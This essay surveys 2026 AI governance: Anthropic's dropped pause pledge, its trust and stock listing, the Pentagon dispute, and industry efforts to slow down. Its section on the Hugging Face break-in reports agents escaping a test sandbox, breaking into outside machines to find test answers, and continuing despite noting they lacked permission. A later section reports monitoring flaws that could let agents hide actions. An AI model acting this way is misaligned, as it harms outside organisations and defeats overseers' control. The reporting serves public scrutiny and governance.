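Anthropic's main attempt to set a norm was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards. The set called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

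In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals adopted similar rules that might later become law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

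By the company's account, the first hope came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content about weapons. It turned them on in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable.

Rivals followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Some companies also built classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its policy encouraged all of this, but others were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in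 November 2023, and an American non-profit, now called METR, had developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy and was promoting it to several laboratories. Anthropic made it easier for the others by going first, but they might have published something anyway.

Anthropic hoped that thresholds would help persuade people, but this mostly failed. Claude began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Because the company wasn't sure whether its own model was dangerous, it had a weak case for asking its competitors to stop.

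### Dropping the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic cited the uncertainty about thresholds and a political climate in which governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. It also thought it could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because it thought this would defeat the purpose.

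The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

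The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and public goals against which it will grade itself. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. The last row below is from the July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which keeps wording added that April.

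| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
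| One competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Any other case, including a close race with careless rivals | "Strongly consider" pausing |

A promise to pause would matter most in a close race with careless rivals, which is also when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could leave the world less safe does not hold in the race model. The risk there is 53% if a third laboratory races and 42% if it always takes full precautions, even though it then almost never wins. For the claim to be true, Anthropic's research and influence would have to lower the risk by more than those 11 points, and would have to disappear once it fell behind. The case for dropping the pledge therefore rests on the same argument as the case for founding the company, and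 someone who doubted that argument in 2021 has no new reason to accept it.

Critics were angrier that Anthropic had broken its word than they were about its reasoning. The commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and had invited people to hold Anthropic to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders considered the commitments broken, and that some had concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Any rivals that copied the strict policy may now weaken theirs too.

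In Anthropic's defence, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company was not lowering any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also announced the change openly, before it reached the levels it thought it could not handle. It would have looked more consistent if it had quietly stretched its definitions, but that would have been less honest. Still, Anthropic could drop its promise once its leaders no longer thought it wise, as Google had done with its pledge on weapons. Dario Amodei has since looked to agreement among the laboratories, and in September 2026 he called for them to slow down together.

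### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders knew from OpenAI that a mission needs some formal protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. It also devised a trust, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special class of stock, Class T, which pays them nothing but lets them elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of these directors was to grow over time and as the company raised more money.

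According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's directors made up a majority of the board by the time of the stock-market listing. The seven founders jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so outside investors cannot outvote the founders, however much stock they buy.

The trust does not fully control its majority on the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four of the seven directors as the trust's, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses only three of them freely. It nominates the fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. In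 a dispute between trustees and founders, each side would have three directors, and the seventh, whom both sides had accepted, would have the deciding vote.

Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee, where she can help vet the trust's deciding nominee.

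NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to work through the directors. They have some say over the safety policy. Since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. But the board decides on changes to the policy and only has to consult the trustees.

The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust. NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must agree to this. If the founders' special share counts in that vote, they could do it alone. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute, for example over whether to delay a model for a few months of extra tests. Because the founders must be unanimous, any one of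 them can block dissolution.

### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Share sales by the company and its founders, together with a private placement, raised $107.3 billion, and the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The listing was the largest in history and the first by a frontier laboratory.

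The new shareholders have few ways to make the company do what they want, but the share price can still influence the people who run it. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees own stock worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A delay that took 1% off the share price would cost them $2.3 billion. Trustees who tried to halt a release would face employees with far more money at stake than OpenAI's had in 2023. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, as La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports. These pledges make greed less of a worry, but the founders' giving, like the OpenAI Foundation's, will still depend on what the company is worth.

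Listing makes it easier for outsiders to sue the company for neglecting its public purpose. Under Delaware law only shareholders can bring such a suit against a public benefit corporation, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which many foundations could afford. Before the listing, an outsider would have needed shares worth many billions of dollars, and the company's consent to buy them. A suit would be hard to win, because judges give wide latitude to directors who have informed themselves and have nothing personal to gain, but it could make embarrassing documents public.

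### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most direct test was a dispute with the Pentagon, which was using Claude and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the military was relying on Claude in operations in Iran at the time, and describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies.

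Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) compare the results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
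| Law at issue | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required, though one of the three judges disagreed |
| Role of Anthropic's public statements | The government had unlawfully retaliated for them | None; the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
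| Outcome | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation upheld |

The appeals court accepted two pieces of evidence that Claude might fail the military when needed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the court held that Anthropic's training of the model was enough, because training alone could limit what the model would do in an operation.

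That reasoning applies well beyond this contract. Every leading laboratory trains its models to decline harmful requests as one of its main safety methods, and a company can't remove the risk the court identified without weakening that method. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law, traditionally a defence against hostile or compromised suppliers, on any American company whose restrictions hinder it.

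Anthropic's refusal does show that founding a laboratory had some benefit. Google's staff asked their employer to refuse similar work and failed, while at Anthropic the people who objected were in charge. Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because most of its customers had nothing to do with the Pentagon, and so it could still list at $1.5 trillion eight weeks after losing its appeal. A smaller laboratory, or one that depended on government contracts, might have had to give in.

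The refusal did less to change what the Pentagon could do, because a government can buy another company's model when one laboratory keeps its own out of a weapon. Google and seven other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The dispute also hurt the founders' claim that a leading laboratory could speak to governments with authority. Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that when Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a think tank aligned with Donald Trump urged the judges to refuse. It pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI, which were meant to win support for regulation but had become an argument for not trusting the company.

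The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, with no ruling yet, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No settlement had been announced. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only stop the Pentagon from barring Claude from its contractors' work, and the department could still buy its AI from someone else.

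## The 2026 attempt to slow the leading laboratories by agreement

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because a laboratory that takes more care than its competitors may fall behind them. In the summer of 2026, employees and chief executives of the leading American laboratories began trying to get all of those laboratories to slow down together. They already knew who the players were, so they did not face Constantin's problem, but no player wanted to slow down alone.

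### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than it puts on its products, but meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both limits, pooled what they had found and searched other companies' machines for the test's answers.

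OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the test itself. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents stuck on an impossible task rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier approaches. Earlier training may also have rewarded similar cheating. Some agents carried on even after noting in their reasoning that they probably had no permission for what they were doing.

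The direct damage was small, but OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warnings. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their 91-page analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May.

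OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three more disclosures of similar accidents by mid-September, in which Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that a model had broken into at least one outside organisation during testing.

### The open letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and that chief executives and chief scientists also signed. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran his own laboratory. The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324 on his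 weblog.

The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. They thought society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask anyone to stop or pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent government action might explain it. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

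The 2026 request was modest and easy to sign, since a chief executive who signed gave up nothing until somebody had built the tools and used them. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 had asked for an actual pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Most of the people who signed that letter did not work at the laboratories, however, whereas the laboratories could not easily have replaced those who signed in 2026.

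### What employees can do

Employees have some influence over a laboratory because few people have their skills, they can leave, and they see models and test results long before the public does. Google's staff used this influence in 2018 to end the company's part in Project Maven, and OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman. The second case shows that employees won't always make a laboratory more careful, since OpenAI's staff opposed a board that was trying to restrain the company.

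The threat to leave is also a poor way to slow the whole field. Someone who moves from one laboratory to its competitor slows the first and speeds up the second. An employee who leaves the industry avoids this, but can no longer see unreleased models. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team and planned to evaluate AI independently, said the companies were "underinvesting in safety". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with bringing worries about safety into the mainstream just before Amodei published his plan. Coxon may therefore have had more influence by leaving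 publicly than by staying, but this works only while such resignations are still news.

A letter signed by people at many companies avoids the problem of moving talent from one company to another, because it makes the same request of all those companies. Its weakness is that the signatories attached no threat to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a quieter way to influence other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also has an incentive to believe this works, because it supports his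 case for running a leading laboratory.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

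He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. The models of 2026 were capable enough to deceive and to carry out attacks, so researchers could study these problems directly. He wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time over safeguards, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done so.

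His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading laboratory gives a team of outside assessors standing access much like an employee's. He called them embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

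Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also supported the plan. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no similar promise. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

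Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. His example fits the view that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That approach works for dangers a company can see in its own model, but it does not stop a competitor that judges badly.

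Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that the companies were raising huge sums to build stronger models while talking of slowing down. Nobody committed to the second step, and Donald Trump and Beijing rejected a slowdown.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The first step had begun before Amodei proposed it. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how it monitored its agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked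 the fixes. OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to say what was missing.

Anthropic offered better terms on 15 October, giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of model design, and that METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators work under tighter rules. For example, SecureBio,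 a non-profit concerned with biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR published its first large report on Anthropic on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's finding that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to help from AI. Some of the evidence came from three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer, so outsiders could not have made the estimate.

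Employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how fast they would have worked otherwise. If the figure is even partly right, a laboratory now loses far more work when an employee resigns than it did a few years ago. Employees' bargaining power may be near its peak, because they will lose most of it if AI learns to do the research without them.

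METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is the report's most alarming conclusion and the hardest to check. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and that METR disclosed that some of the findings that had most informed its view of the risk had been removed. Readers at least know that material is missing, which they might not have known under the terms of the OpenAI pilot. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

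In December Mowshowitz wrote that laboratories were still not giving evaluators everything an employee can see, because they had intellectual property to protect. Some tension between access and secrecy will probably remain, because an evaluator who wants to know how fast a laboratory is moving, and why, needs the facts that would help a competitor most.

### What the laboratories stopped

Both companies halted some of their work between August and December. Most stoppages affected either pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, or reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

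| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Claude's break-ins at three organisations |
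| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent that got past internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Safety concerns among its researchers |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next Claude | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, by its own account |

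OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August in response to the break-in and to the abilities of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in early September. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Each stoppage before November came after a company had found something wrong with its own models. The company could stop without anyone else's agreement, and it had strong reasons to, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. These stoppages would probably have happened without the open letter or Amodei's essay, and OpenAI's August pauses came before the essay.

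Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a pause caused by persuasion. Amodei described it as an attempt "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not a response to any security incident (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He promised to extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems, and was building restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model could help build its successors (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026).

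Even this case is mixed, because Amodei was responding partly to an accident at a competitor. He had named the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He also already ran the company and had worried about AI risk for a decade. Nobody has shown that the same argument can persuade leaders who start out unconvinced to stop their laboratory's work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks less significant given METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, since six weeks without any progress would lower that rate over a year to about 1.7 times. The real effect is smaller, because the delay applies to pretraining and other research continues. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the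 announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

### Why an agreement is hard

Pachocki came closest to proposing terms for a real agreement. On 22 November he suggested that developers commit to a common limit on their models until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI, perhaps including a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

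Pachocki expected models to gain new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −log q totalling 1,000 for each. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, they score 0.80 and 0.67. The first would be well short of Pachocki's range and the second already past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, provided all the laboratories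 used the same text and none had trained on it.

*OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it. He did publish OpenAI's own figures, and he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Without an agreement, such openness could backfire, since hostile teams in the race model can take more risks when they know a race is close.

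Commentators often compare the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did. A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on catching cheats quickly. Two laboratories decide every three months whether to keep to an agreed pace or race. Each gets 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round both would race, because racing pays better whatever the other does. Over many rounds, each can threaten to race for good once it catches the other cheating. Let p be the chance that the contest is still open after another round, and k the number of rounds it takes to catch a cheat. Keeping the agreement pays only if

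pᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

For the agreement to hold, each laboratory has to think the contest is likely enough to continue for another round. If cheating can be caught after one round, that probability has to be at least 33%. If catching it takes four rounds, the probability has to be at least 76%. Embedded evaluators would help by detecting cheating sooner. But a laboratory that expects self-improving AI to settle the contest soon, the same belief that makes an agreement seem urgent, will think another round is unlikely and so have little to lose by cheating.

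Companies outside an agreement can gain from it without cheating. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. Chinese developers are a larger problem. Amodei puts the American lead over them at 6 to 12 months at most in nearly all cases, but he hoped slowing down would gain a year or two. An agreement among American companies could not provide that much time without giving up the lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed. It might slow somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and copying, but he has not shown that these would be enough.

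Competition law is another obstacle, even for companies that want to agree. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output whatever the reasons. They could treat a joint pause this way because it is formally an agreement not to develop or release products. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not count, because the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

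The legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged. If each laboratory decides for itself when to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If they all sign contracts with a common auditor who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove a cartel existed. Pachocki's common limits, to which developers would be "committed", look closer to a formal pact than to separate decisions. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

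Officials could issue guidance that protects some forms of cooperation on safety, and an earlier article in Lawfare proposed legal safe harbours for it. Felstead thought a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies that slow down because Congress orders them to are not conspiring, but he did not expect one soon. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for such a law. The law would extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to between 60 and 90 days for every leading developer, and would let regulators block models they judged too dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would hold this power. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), thought the plan too weak and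 called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

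## The United States government: advice, laws and election money

Only the federal government could pass a law like the one Amodei asked for in November 2026. It has authority over five of the ten leading developers, including those with the strongest models. Unlike the donors, directors and employees in the cases so far, it can pass laws that bind all five at once, control their exports and decide whether to buy from them.

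The US government could also build strong AI itself, though so far it has mostly been a customer, and there is no public sign of a federal project rivalling the leading laboratories. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu warned that the Defense Department depended on developers' permission to use the most advanced models. A government that wanted its own strong AI quickly would probably take over a laboratory, because starting one from nothing would take too long. People who had spent years persuading that laboratory's managers would then have to start again with the government.

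Safety-minded groups have tried to influence Washington with advisers and election money. They have also gone around it, to the state legislatures.

### Advisers and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and doesn't need a vote in Congress. This one relied on a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any public model had needed. They also had to share the results of their safety tests. The department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. Most of the order concerned the government's own work, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies it that way in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure,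 and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had taken a seat on OpenAI's board, had paid for some of the expertise behind this. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technical experts it places in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's fellows were working on AI in offices drafting AI bills. In December, Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the executive order.

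Critics thought the fellows were drawing Congress's attention towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. They also thought that licensing AI developers, a popular idea among people worried about catastrophe, would protect established laboratories from new competitors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

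Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or tell them what to advise. Congress has used outside fellows for decades because it has few technical experts of its own, and Politico later found that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to pay for AI fellows. Horizon's reply is a better answer to the charge that donors control fellows than to the charge that fellows are selected for their views, since a donor doesn't need to instruct anyone if applicants already tend to share its concerns. But politicians can ignore a fellow's advice, and it is hard to trace any clause of the order to a donor.

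*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good policy therefore isn't capture. The researchers asked 17 experts from academia, government and civil society which of 15 mechanisms of influence AI companies use. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting, which means steering the conversation towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information that officials need.

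Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, so its grants fall outside this definition of capture unless its ties to the laboratories count. Its methods are similar, though, because paying for researchers and staff can set an agenda. Wei and colleagues also list policymakers' tendency to adopt the views of people they know as a route of influence. Their interviewees worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put some goals too far ahead of others. Critics accused the donor network of the last of these.

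Companies had far more people trying to influence Congress than the donor network did. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Their interviews with 17 people outside the companies are weaker evidence, because they record opinions and can't measure how much any mechanism changed a policy.

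Whatever the advisers achieved with the order did not last long, because Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. He was following the advice of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become his chief adviser on AI, according to The Week's *AI*, a round-up of commentary. A president can issue such an order, or cancel a predecessor's, without anyone else's vote. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. By October 2026 the Commerce Department was reviewing top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by voluntary arrangement, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Training officials to test models may have done more good than the order itself.

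### What the states passed

Most American frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, and the state can regulate them without the president's signature. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

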